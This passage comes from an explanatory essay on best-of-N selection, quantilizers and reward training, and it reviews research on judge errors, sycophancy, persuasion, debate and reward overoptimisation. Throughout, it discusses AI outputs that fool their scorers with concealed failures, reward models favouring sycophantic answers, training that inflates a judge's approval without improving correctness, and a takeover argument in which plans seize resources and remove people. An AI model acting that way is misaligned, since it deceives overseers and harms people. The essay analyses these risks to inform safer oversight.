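When errors are normally distributed, recovery equals the correlation between score and true value. All five judges come within six percentage points of this rule if the correlation is measured among responses to the same prompt. The rule also fits a set of 512 mathematics problems with definite right answers, where the correlation is 0.30 and recovery is 30%.

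The rule can fail badly, though. Landesberg found that GPT-4.1-nano, a cheap model, had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 with the reference, GPT-5.2, and a recovery of 2%. The rule also failed badly in a pilot where all four answers came from one generator, as in ordinary best-of-N: GPT-4.1-mini had a correlation of 0.70 across all answers but 0.29 within a prompt, and a recovery of 2.2%. The pilot used only 24 prompts, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the result is a reason to measure recovery directly on the candidates one will use.

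### Finding the sound report

*Time to REFLECT* tested a task similar to the reader's choice between several reports. The researchers collected reports by AI research agents and records of the agents' work, then had a language model insert one fault into a copy of each. Two annotators checked that the fault was present in the copy and absent from the original. A judge succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score than the copy.

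The best judge for each kind of fault succeeded 46% of the time for faults in reasoning, 55% for faults in tool use and 48% for faults in the final report. So about half the time, even the best judge didn't give a higher score when a fault that two people had confirmed was absent. These rates don't show that the judges did worse than chance, because equal scores counted as failures, whereas a real selector would break ties at random.

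The judges did worse when they had to pick the original from a group with four to seven faulty versions. Some of that drop is inevitable, since there are more wrong options to choose from. The drop was larger for the long records of an agent's work than for final reports, which are easier to compare. Because the researchers inserted the faults, the test measures how well judges notice such faults but not how often real winners contain them.

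In one small test, a model judge did worse than taking the first sample. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, sampled four answers to each of 30 questions that require combining facts from several documents. The judge, DeepSeek-R1-7B, chose a correct answer for 10.0% of the questions. The first sample was correct for 13.3%, and the most common answer (the majority vote) was correct for 20.0%.

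Those percentages are 3, 4 and 6 questions out of 30, so the judge scored only one question below the first sample. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad call the judge "actively harmful" on this evidence, which seems too strong because it was slightly ahead in their larger tests. On 500 school mathematics problems it scored 56.8%, against 55.4% for the first sample and 55.8% for a majority vote. On 300 of the document questions it scored 15.7%, against 15.3% for both alternatives. It is safer to conclude that this judge added almost nothing.

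### A judge with a checklist

Selecting answers by a judge's approval worked much better in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Language models answered medical and scientific questions that each came with a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should do. Two judge models scored 4, 8, 20 or 40 answers per question against the rubric and kept the best. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model than either judge, then graded the selected answers.

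The winners beat a single draw in all 32 combinations the researchers tried. The average gain was 7.8 points out of 100 at N = 4 and 17.2 at N = 40, with no sign of a downturn. The average candidate scored about the same as a single draw at every N, so the gain came from the judges' choices.

The rubric probably explains much of the contrast with Zhou's result. It lists what to look for, so the judge doesn't have to decide from general impressions whether an answer is right. But the final grader was also a language model, and these benchmarks mark answers by rubric, so an answer that only appears to meet the criteria could get a high score from both the judge and the grader. The gains are therefore better evidence that the selected answers fit the rubric than that they would satisfy a doctor.

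Zhang, Li and colleagues also had the judges choose which partial answers the generator should continue, which was harder than judging finished answers. This usually helped, but for one generator on the science questions, the result was worse than a single ordinary answer at every budget tested.

### Answers that agree with the user

When human preferences supply the score, a common worry is *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 human comparisons of answers from a dataset Anthropic had collected. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this match was consistently one of the best predictors of their choices. They also preferred truthful answers.

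The researchers then ran best-of-N with N up to 32, using the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its 2023 assistant, Claude 2. Selection reduced two kinds of sycophancy. The selected responses were less likely than single random responses to change a factual answer to suit a user's hint, or to go along with a user who had attributed a poem to the wrong poet.

The reward model still seemed to score responses somewhat higher for agreeing with the user. When Sharma and colleagues started the conversation with a request for truthful answers, the responses that the same reward model scored highest were less sycophantic.

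A harder test used 266 misconceptions. The researchers told a model to agree with the user's mistake, drew 4,096 answers for each misconception and kept the one with the highest reward. Selection still made the answers more truthful on average, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic. An oracle that always preferred a truthful answer reduced this to about 25%, presumably the cases where none of the answers was truthful. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the 4,096 answers included a truthful one, but the reward model scored a sycophantic answer higher.

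This generator was meant to agree with the user, so the test is weak evidence of how often ordinary assistants do so. It does show that a reward model can miss errors in convincing answers. To make the false answers as convincing as possible, Sharma and colleagues also used best-of-4,096 to pick the sycophantic answers with the highest reward, and compared them with truthful answers that explained the mistake. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model gave the sycophantic answer the higher score 45% of the time. Crowd workers who couldn't look anything up generally preferred the truthful explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

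In these comparisons, the reward model preferred the sycophantic answer 95% of the time when the truthful answer only corrected the user and gave no explanation. Best-of-N sampling with a reward model like this can reject a correct answer because it is brief.

### Replies chosen to persuade

Selection can also target persuasion directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models argue for a political position in conversations with UK adults. In some conversations, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a reward model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The researchers had trained the reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations in which they had measured how far people's opinions moved. For comparison, the same models also held conversations without this selection.

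With two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, selection moved people's opinions by an extra 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. A model with web search rated each claim's accuracy, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

Falsehoods don't seem to have made the replies more persuasive. Replies chosen by the reward model contained about one extra factual claim per conversation, and across the study's conditions, more claims went with more persuasion. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. They also found no link between inaccurate claims and persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The loss of accuracy therefore looks like a by-product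 of choosing information-dense replies, which could happen without anyone intending it.

A drop of two percentage points is small. But the selection happened at every turn of conversations that averaged seven turns, so its effects could build up, unlike those of a single choice among 12 replies.

The method did less for the leading commercial models of the time, including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Choosing the highest-scoring of 12 or 20 replies raised their persuasiveness by only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models gave more consistent replies, so the reward model had less variation to select from.

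### Lone advisers and debaters

Persuasive arguments may do less harm if someone can answer them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. A judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story without reading the story. In one set-up, a model that had read the story argued for one answer, which was wrong half of the time. In the other, two models that had read it argued for opposite answers over three rounds. For each argument, the model wrote up to 16 versions, and GPT-4-Turbo chose the one it expected the judge to find most persuasive.

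When a model judge heard from only one adviser, its accuracy fell as N increased. Selection made advisers more persuasive, especially those arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so their arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve.

In debates, the judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Debaters did better when defending the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their skill. This is less direct evidence about N, because the debaters differed in both language model and amount of selection, and the choice of model affected persuasiveness most.

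The main tests used best-of-16 throughout and gave these accuracies:

| Judge | No help | Lone adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Even a single adviser selected for persuasiveness was better than no help, although it argued for the wrong answer half the time. With human judges, debate worked better than a single adviser at N = 16, but N didn't vary, so we can't tell from these results whether more selection would have helped or harmed the judges.

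A reader choosing between eight reports is somewhere between these cases. The reports may contradict each other, which could alert the reader to a problem, but none was written to respond to the others. If all eight make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

The debate result also depended on evidence the judge could trust. Both debaters and advisers could quote the story, and software marked whether each quotation matched the text. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supported it.

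## Is random generation safer than selection?

A random draw is less likely than a best-of-N winner to be a concealed failure, but it is much less likely to be good. Drawing until a candidate is good enough and then stopping usually does better than either. How safe this approach is depends on the generator. Some people argue that when the goal is hard enough, even a random choice among the plans that achieve it would be disastrous.

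### What a random draw avoids

The score plays no part in a random draw, so scoring errors, including those caused by the observer's blind spots, can't make any behaviour more common. In the example with three kinds of candidate, where a real success scores 8 and a concealed failure scores 10, a random draw is a concealed failure 1 time in 1,000, compared with 95 times in 1,000 for the best of 100.

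*Embedded Agency* compares random generation to picking blindly from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely to be safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. But choosing the apple that scores highest by a faulty standard could mean choosing the rotten one.

However, a random draw is a real success only 9.9% of the time. How much this matters depends on how much harm a visible failure does. A reader who receives a report that stops halfway can throw it away and ask for another. But if a trade or a change to a running system takes effect before anyone looks at it, visible failures do damage too. Selection may well be safer in that case, because random generation goes wrong about nine times in ten.

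### Many random draws

Random generation also produces rare failures if people use it often enough. Suppose one report in a thousand is a concealed failure on average, and a thousand readers each act on one random report. The chance that at least one of those reports is a concealed failure is 63%. The best of 1,000 is a concealed failure with the same probability, because both depend on whether the thousand draws include one. Selection changes which reports people act on. If the draws include a concealed failure, with best-of-1,000 a single reader acts on it and nobody uses the other 999 reports.

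Whether random generation is safer depends on whether we hold fixed the number of reports acted on or the number of draws. For the same number of reports acted on, random generation is far safer. A thousand random reports contain one concealed failure on average, while a thousand best-of-1,000 winners contain about 632. For the same number of draws, selection can't do worse than acting on every draw, because it acts on only one from each pool. A company that replaces best-of-16 with single draws, and uses the freed draws to take on sixteen times as many tasks, should expect at least as many concealed failures as before.

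### How large a search?

The siren-world argument came with a proposal to limit the search. If people inspected a thousand random worlds and picked the best-looking one, they would be very unlikely to come across either a siren world or a good one. Searching more worlds makes both more likely, and the argument's proponent guessed that it would take at least a trillion to find a good one.

A critic asked why the size of the search should matter, since the average share of siren worlds is the same in a sample of any size. The proponent replied that a siren world ranks first if the sample contains even one, so the risk depends on the chance that it contains any. If one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren, a search of 10^101 worlds would contain about ten acceptable ones and have about a one in 10^19 chance of containing a siren.

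The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let g be the share of draws that are good and f the share that are fakes which outscore them, with both small. The chance of finding nothing good in N draws is about e^(−Ng), and the chance of including a fake is about Nf. Their sum is smallest at

N = log(g/f) / g

and the chance of a bad result is then about

(f/g) × (1 + log(g/f))

For the three kinds of report, where good ones outnumber fakes 99 to 1, this gives an N of about 46 and a 5.7% chance of failure. The exact figures are 45 and 5.3%. A best-of-N search can therefore be safe, but only if good candidates vastly outnumber fakes.

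The right N depends on f, which the observer can't estimate from the scores because the observer doesn't recognise fakes. Someone who assumed that fakes were a hundred times rarer than they are would choose too large an N without noticing the mistake.

The proponent also suggested considering only realistic worlds. If humanity faces 25 yes-or-no decisions, there are about 33 million possible outcomes. That is probably too few to include a marketing world, unless one of the decisions is to switch on an AI that works to impress the inspectors. The outcomes are also more likely to include an acceptable one, because people picked those 25 decisions for their importance.

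This second suggestion works by changing the generator. A critic noticed something similar in the claim that a random acceptable world would probably be fine. The claim sounds right partly because we imagine plausible worlds, and a world is more plausible if people with human values would act to bring it about. If the critic is right, much of the safety comes from those people, and less comes from the randomness than it seems.

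### Taking the first acceptable candidate

Another commenter proposed taking the first world that meets the standard, and the proponent agreed that this was better than a best-of-N search of limited size. This proposal is a form of *satisficing*, or settling for an option that is good enough.

If the reader accepts any report that scores 8 or more, 10% of draws qualify, and 99% of those are real successes. The accepted report therefore has a 1% chance of being a concealed failure, however many draws it took to find.

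If the reader gives up after N draws, a formula from Iyengar gives the chance of ending with a real success:

g / (g + f) × (1 − (1 − g − f)^N)

The first factor is the chance that a candidate that passes is genuine, and the second is the chance that at least one candidate passes. Iyengar derives this formula for a random pick among all the accepted candidates, which succeeds exactly as often as taking the first but needs more draws. With a limit of 45 draws, taking the first accepted candidate gives a real success 98.1% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the best of 45.

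The table compares four rules. The last column shows how bad a concealed failure can be before the rule does more harm than good, if a real success is worth 1 and a visible failure 0.

| Rule | Real success | Concealed failure | Highest tolerable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 9.9% | 0.1% | 99 |
| First candidate scoring 8 or more | 99% | 1% | 99 |
| Best of 10 | 64.1% | 1.0% | 64 |
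| Best of 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 9.5 |

A random draw is better than the best of 100 if a concealed failure does more than about 8.6 times as much harm as a success does good. But taking the first acceptable report yields ten times as many successes and ten times as many concealed failures as a random draw, so both methods do more good than harm only when that ratio is below 99. In that range, the first acceptable report is better than a random draw because its net benefit is ten times as large. Above 99, using no report is best. A random draw is therefore never the best option in this example, unless the ten draws an average search takes require too much computation to be worthwhile.

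The 1% does depend on the generator. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to do mathematics, gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong as

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

where α is the chance that a draw is correct and ε the chance that the checker passes a wrong answer. (The formula assumes that the checker passes every correct one.) The number of draws doesn't appear in it. In the report example ε is about 0.11%. If the task gets harder and α falls from 9.9% to 1%, the share of fakes among accepted reports rises from 1% to about 10%. At an α of 0.1% it is more than half.

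So insisting on an acceptable answer to every question is risky, and giving up early helps. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the credit for a correct one, the best policy for all four models they plotted was to stop after at most five attempts. When the penalty was high enough, the best policy was to make no attempts at all.

They also found that on HumanEval, a single unselected program from GPT-4o was correct more often than the programs selected from several weaker models, even if those models could resample without limit until a program passed the ordinary tests.

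Satisficing has a different weakness when the candidates are plans by a capable AI. One effective way to reach a modest target is to build another system that pursues it without limit. Such a plan would pass the threshold as easily as a harmless one.

### Quantilizers

A threshold fixes the minimum score, but the amount of selection depends on what fraction of draws pass. Every passing behaviour, including any dangerous one, becomes ten times as common as under random generation if 10% of draws pass, and a million times as common if one in a million passes.

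A *quantilizer* fixes the amount of selection instead. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced the work in 2015. It ranks the generator's possible outputs by score and draws at random from the top fraction q, which the user chooses. With q = 1 this is random generation, and as q approaches zero it becomes a search for the highest score the generator can reach. Outputs in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely as under random generation and the rest are never drawn, so no behaviour's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q.

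Best-of-N has the same kind of limit with N in place of 1/q. The table applies both rules to the three kinds of report.

| q and N | Quantilizer: real success | Quantilizer: concealed failure | Best-of-N: real success | Best-of-N: concealed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 2 | 19.8% | 0.2% | 18.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 and 10 | 99% | 1% | 64.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 and 100 | 90% | 10% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
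| 0.001 and 1,000 | 0% | 100% | 36.8% | 63.2% |

At q = 0.01, the top 1% of draws contains all the concealed failures (0.1%), and real successes fill the remaining 0.9%, so one pick in ten is a concealed failure. The best of 100 is a concealed failure almost as often, 9.5% of the time, because concealed failures have the highest scores and taking the best of 100 also multiplies the probability of the highest-scoring behaviours by nearly 100. The rate is slightly below 10% because a pool of 100 occasionally contains more than one concealed failure, and only one can be selected.

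The rules differ more in the other rows. At q = 0.1, the top fraction happens to be exactly the acceptable reports, so the quantilizer matches the first-acceptable rule, while the best of ten is often a visible failure because none of the ten is acceptable. At q = 0.001, the top fraction consists entirely of concealed failures. Once q is as small as the share of concealed failures, a quantilizer offers no protection, and with these numbers it is worse than best-of-N.

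A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* describes building a quantilizer from a language model by sampling to estimate the score at which the top fraction begins, then drawing candidates until one scores above it. The commenter calls best-of-N simpler and almost as good. The table supports this for q = 0.01 but not for q = 0.1.

### What a quantilizer guarantees

Suppose each behaviour does some amount of harm, possibly zero, that the score leaves out, and that the average over the generator's draws is k. The quantilizer makes no behaviour more than 1/q times as likely as random generation does, so its average harm is at most k/q. Drawing from the top 10% therefore does at most ten times as much harm on average as random generation, and drawing from the top 1% at most a hundred times as much. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which behaviours cause it.

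Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the guarantee in terms of true value:

average true value ≥ average score − k/q

Suppose one report in a thousand is a concealed failure that deserves 0 out of 10 but gets 10 from the reader, and all other reports get the scores they deserve. Then k is 0.01. At q = 0.1, the average score is 8.02 and the guarantee is 7.92. At q = 0.01, the average score rises to 8.2 but the guarantee falls to 7.2. The guarantee for random generation is only 2.59. In each case the true average equals the guarantee, because all the overrated reports are at the top, which is the worst case.

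Drawing at random from the top fraction of candidates limits the damage wherever the fakes rank. One reader of *explained simply quantilizers* asked why we shouldn't instead always pick, say, the candidate at the 95th percentile. In the report example, that would give a real success every time, but only because we know the fakes are above the 95th percentile. If they were at the 95th percentile, the rule would pick a fake every time.

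Taylor proved that a quantilizer gives the best possible guarantee when the score can overrate behaviour by any amount but underrate it by at most a fixed amount. Carey analysed other assumptions, but still assumed that the score overrates the generator's draws by at most k on average.

| Possible errors in the score | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited overrating, limited underrating | Quantilizer |
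| Limited overrating, unlimited underrating | Random generation, or simply the highest score |
| Unlimited in both directions | Random generation |

The theory comes closest to supporting random generation as the safest option when the only limit on the observer's errors is their average over ordinary draws. These are worst-case guarantees, and a rule without one may still do better in practice.

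Carey also ran experiments on three simple games with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward for as long as possible, but its score measured only how far it leaned forward. In another, a car earned its score by being far to the right, although its real task was to finish quickly. The third, a pinball game, awarded points even when the player trapped the ball between two bumpers forever.

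For each game, Carey collected human demonstrations and trained an imitator on all of them, which corresponds to random generation. The quantilizers imitated only the higher-scoring demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning system maximised the score. That system got high scores and low true value in all three games, and the quantilizers beat it each time. But they clearly beat the plain imitator only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too generous.

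One possible explanation is a shortage of data. There were only 380 pinball demonstrations, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would learn from about 38 of them. The experiments are also weak evidence about best-of-N, because reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-N with a modest N, can produce behaviour that the demonstrators would almost never show.

Repeated use is a known weakness of quantilization. If a trading system quantilizes each day's trades separately at q = 0.1, a ruinous ten-day sequence could become up to 10^10 times as likely as under random generation. Quantilizing the whole ten-day plan at once would limit the increase to a factor of ten, but someone would have to generate and score ten-day plans.

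The biggest open question is where to find a trustworthy generator. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. A quantilizer would then hardly ever choose to reduce cancer deaths by spreading another fatal disease, or to hand the task to an unlimited maximiser, however well those plans scored, because a person would be very unlikely to choose them. But *Embedded Agency* describes finding such a distribution as an unsolved problem, and any flaws in the distribution would carry over to the quantilizer.

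One critic used bits to express how the risk of selection depends on the generator. Drawing from the top quarter of human actions is roughly as powerful as letting a perfect optimiser choose a two-bit random seed for an imitation of a human. Drawing from the top 1% corresponds to 6.6 bits. Two bits of help to a sensible person seem harmless, but if the generator instead produces every possible program with some probability, and favours short ones, a fairly small number of bits could be enough to select a dangerous one.

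### When the goal is very hard

One argument, made in 2023, is that randomness doesn't protect us once we require success at something extremely difficult. The example is a plan picked at random from every plan that anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely. All we know about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as running a fast simulation of an entire human brain. The argument's proponent thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

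Whatever the goal, a plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes possible sources of interference, including people. The proponent therefore thinks the danger lies in the plans themselves, whoever or whatever comes up with them, and does not depend on malice.

This is the first-acceptable rule with an extremely demanding standard. The observer correctly judges whether the plan works, but that test leaves out nearly everything else people care about, and requiring success may select for plans that ignore those things.

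The conclusion depends on how difficult the goal is. Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in a million involves seizing resources on a huge scale. For an easy goal, such plans might succeed half the time and ordinary plans a tenth of the time, so about five in a million successful plans would be dangerous. For a very hard goal, the resource-seizing plans might succeed once in a thousand times and ordinary plans once in a trillion, so about 99.9% of successful plans would be dangerous, even though the generator is the same.

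A quantilizer has the same problem, because the limit on how much its selection can amplify harm also limits how much it can amplify success. At q = 0.01, it would choose a dangerous plan at most once in 10,000 tries, but it would achieve the hard goal only about once in ten million.

Critics have disputed the claim that dangerous plans dominate. One pointed out that a complete plan for taking over the world might be much longer than a gentler plan for the same goal, and the argument gives shorter plans more weight. Many variations on a takeover plan may work, but each gets less weight because of its extra length. The conclusion would follow more easily if the search favoured plans by their chance of success, but that would be optimisation rather than the random draw the argument was supposed to be about. A system that took the first plan that seemed good enough might or might not pick a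 dangerous one, depending on which plans it tends to think of.

Other critics said that AI systems don't sample plans this way. One can describe any process, including a careful engineer's work, as a random draw from some distribution, so the word "random" doesn't support the conclusion unless the distribution is specified. Language models learn mostly from human writing, and one can ask them how a person would do something. The set of plans that people would use is very different from the set of all plans that would work.

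The proponent had anticipated part of this, arguing that a system can predict people very well without resembling them, just as a weather model doesn't have to resemble a cloud, so learning from human text doesn't guarantee human-like plans. One defender conceded that the argument needed rewording. In the revised version, human plans have special features that come from our biology and culture, and plans from artificial networks will differ from them far more than people's plans differ from each other. Critics answered that models trained on human writing pick up much of how people think.

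The critics seem right that the original thought experiment has little bearing on generators like today's language models, which don't sample anything close to uniformly from all the plans that could be written. Its point about difficulty still holds, though. If a generator often succeeds by ordinary means, requiring success barely changes the kind of plan we get. But when nobody has come close to achieving a goal, there are few ordinary successes to imitate, and the plans that work could be unlike most of what the generator produces.

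## How does best-of-N compare with training on the same score?

Training on a score can exploit the same errors as best-of-N, but to a much greater extent. Best-of-N makes a concealed failure at most N times as common as in a random draw, while training can make it the generator's usual output. Training on a score also makes that score less useful for checking the result, which is a reason to train several models and discard those that fail a check instead of training on the check.

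### Choosing answers or changing the generator

Best-of-N leaves the generator as it was, so anyone who stops selecting gets ordinary random draws again. Reinforcement learning changes the generator. One common version has four steps:

1. The generator makes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A reward model or a test scores each attempt.
3. Training adjusts the generator so that attempts scoring above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely.
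4. The adjusted generator makes the next group of attempts.

Because of step 4, each batch of attempts builds on all the earlier ones, and small shifts can add up to behaviour the original generator almost never produced.

Best-of-N also uses extra compute on every answer, while training uses it up front. Best-of-16 needs 15 extra draws per answer. A training run with 102,400 attempts, the size of a typical run in one study discussed below, uses as many draws as best-of-16 adds over about 6,800 answers. After that, the trained generator uses less compute overall, not counting the training updates.

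### The same gain at a different distance

In 2022 Gao and colleagues ran both methods against the same kind of proxy reward model and checked the results with the same gold model. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original generator, measured by KL, for the same improvement. It also moved much further before overoptimisation set in. Its gold score followed a different curve from the one for best-of-N:

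gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is again the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the reinforcement learning runs. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. For best-of-N, it disappears at twice the distance of its peak.

Comparing the methods at equal KL does not show that reinforcement learning is less effective or safer than best-of-N, because training can change a generator in ways that add to the KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores, but its gold score peaked higher. They conclude that KL is a bad way to compare the two methods, though it is a good way to track either one. A KL limit that proved safe for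 best-of-N therefore doesn't show how much training is safe.

They also tried penalising KL during training. This did no better on the gold score than stopping training early, although they suspect the result depends on the settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train a generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rate, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. Runs with loose KL limits often did best after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well. The decline is therefore better established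 than the exact difference between the two formulas.

### Behaviour the generator almost never produces

Researchers disagree about how much training adds beyond what selection could find. The usual test gives the original generator many attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, which is best-of-N with a perfect scorer. If training only makes existing successes more reliable, the original generator should match the trained one given enough attempts.

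In a training run that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, training raised the model's single-attempt success by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success with 64 attempts per problem from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop is small and comes from one run, and results on other tasks favour training. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent for knowledge tasks, and after three rounds its best of 2 beat the original model's best of 16. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that matching its trained model would take between a million and 100 million draws per task from an early checkpoint. This estimate is very rough because it extends straight lines far beyond the measured range.

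Part of the disagreement may come from how the training gives credit. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a single competition problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Success rose to 10.2% when only a correct final answer earned a reward, and to 92.2% when the model also earned partial credit for intermediate steps. Training can therefore make a rare behaviour common if the score rewards progress towards it, although this is an idealised case because the researchers built the partial credit from the known solution to that one problem.

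That also applies to bad behaviour. If a reader gives a report a few more marks for each awkward detail it leaves out, training can move the generator towards a false report with no awkward details, one omission at a time, even if the original generator never wrote one. Best-of-N can select such a report only if one of the N samples already leaves them all out.

With all-or-nothing rewards, a rare behaviour has to succeed by chance before training can reinforce it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often this has to happen. They trained small language models on a puzzle game in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so switching to the hammer is usually better after the key fails twice. They varied how often the models had seen anyone switch in time.

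A group of attempts could teach the switch only if at least one of them used the hammer and won. The expected number of such groups, calculated before training, predicted whether a run would learn to switch. One run in ten learned when the expected number was about 10, half did when it was about 35, and nine in ten did when it was about 80. When switching was too rare, training reduced it further. Most runs learned to switch on all nine test rules or on none. In one run, the probability of switching on a particular rule rose by 93 percentage points, although the model had never tried the alternative tool on that rule during training.

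Best-of-N makes a rare behaviour more common smoothly as N grows, by at most a factor of N, without the threshold or spread seen in training. In the data-analysis example, one report in a thousand conceals a failure, so a group of eight contains such a report 0.8% of the time. If the threshold there were also 35 groups containing one, training would have a 50% chance of making the model conceal failures habitually after about 4,400 groups, or 35,000 reports. This is only an illustration, because the threshold depends on the training method and a graded score works differently from a win or a loss. But it suggests why a short training run could look safer than best-of-N and a longer one much worse.

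### Training on a judge's approval

In Zhou's coding experiment, best-of-16 raised a judge's approval far more than it raised correctness. The same paper, *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, also tests training on a judge's approval. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions and judged them itself, without a reference answer. Zhou then trained the model to make the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou did this twice and tested the result on 1,319 new questions.

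| | Approval before | Approval after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play training, mathematics | 72% | 94% | 21% | 20% |
| Best-of-16, coding | 47% | 88% | 27% | 29% |

The tasks and models differ, so the rows can't show which method is worse. With both methods, approval rose a lot and correctness hardly changed. But the trained model gets its 94% approval with only one draw, and its errors have changed. The original judge accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before self-play and 91% afterwards. Answers that were both wrong and accepted rose from about 51% to 72% of all answers. Judges from other companies, which the training had never used, also accepted more of the wrong answers.

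Zhou repeated the training, rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's approval, to check whether the training method had caused the inflation. The judge's approval stayed level and accuracy rose by about three percentage points, which is good evidence that the inflation came from rewarding approval.

The result is less general than the headline figures suggest. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, about 84% of its answers were correct before training, and the gap between approval and accuracy after training was only about 9 points. With Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, approval rose sharply in three of five training runs and not at all in the other two. The outcome of training on a flawed score can therefore depend on chance, so one good run is weak evidence that the next will also be good.

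### Training on the winners

Best-of-N turns into a form of training if a developer trains the generator to imitate the winners, draws new candidates from it and selects again. Suppose each new generator copies the winners' distribution perfectly, N is 10 and the generator starts with the usual three kinds of report. After one round, the share of concealed failures is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^10 = 1.0%

The second round starts from that 1.0% (0.996% before rounding) instead of 0.1%:

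1 − (1 − 0.00996)^10 = 9.5%

| Rounds of training on winners | Visible failure | Real success | Concealed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | under 0.01% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 3 | about 0 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 4 | about 0 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

These shares are for single draws from each new generator. Three rounds with N = 10 give the same distribution as one round with N = 1,000, because each round raises the chance of avoiding a concealed failure to the tenth power. A developer who checked the reports properly after two rounds would find nine in ten of them sound, up from one in ten, and might take this as a reason to run a third round, which ruins the generator.

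*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for a noisier kind of selection. Its motivating example is an image generator whose users might see four pictures and keep one, which is then used to train the next generator. In the paper's model, the user picks among K candidates with probabilities proportional to e^score. One round multiplies any output's probability by less than K. But if the rounds continue, the generator converges on only the highest-scoring outputs that the original could produce, so the reports would eventually all be concealed failures.

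They also show that when K is very large, t rounds of selection have the same effect as reinforcement learning on the score with a KL penalty of weight 1/t.

Mixing data from the original generator into every training round bounds the trained generator's KL divergence from the original, but how much this helps depends on the proportions. If half of each round's data is best-of-10 winners and half comes from the original generator, concealed failures still grow about fivefold per round at first and level off at about half of all output. If winners make up only 5% of the data, concealed failures level off at 0.19%, but real successes rise only from 9.9% to about 13%. Concealed failures stay rare only if winners make up less than roughly 1/N of the data.

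Real training copies winners imperfectly, and the resulting changes give the next round something new to select. Eicher simulated models with "beliefs", both with and without such random changes. Without them, stronger selection mostly made the population settle sooner. When beliefs could mutate between generations, strong selection raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but the true value fell slightly as selection grew stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083.

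In Eicher's simulation, updating the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when it was the only measure used. Making the evaluator steadily better at recognising true value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell. Combining both measures with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points without lowering test scores. The sizes of these effects don't carry over to real models, but the simulation suggests that a fixed test is a poor safeguard while the models keep changing.

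### Discarding whole models

Candidates can also be whole trained models. Suppose a developer has a test for *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The developer can train models to pass the test, or train them without it and discard any that fail.

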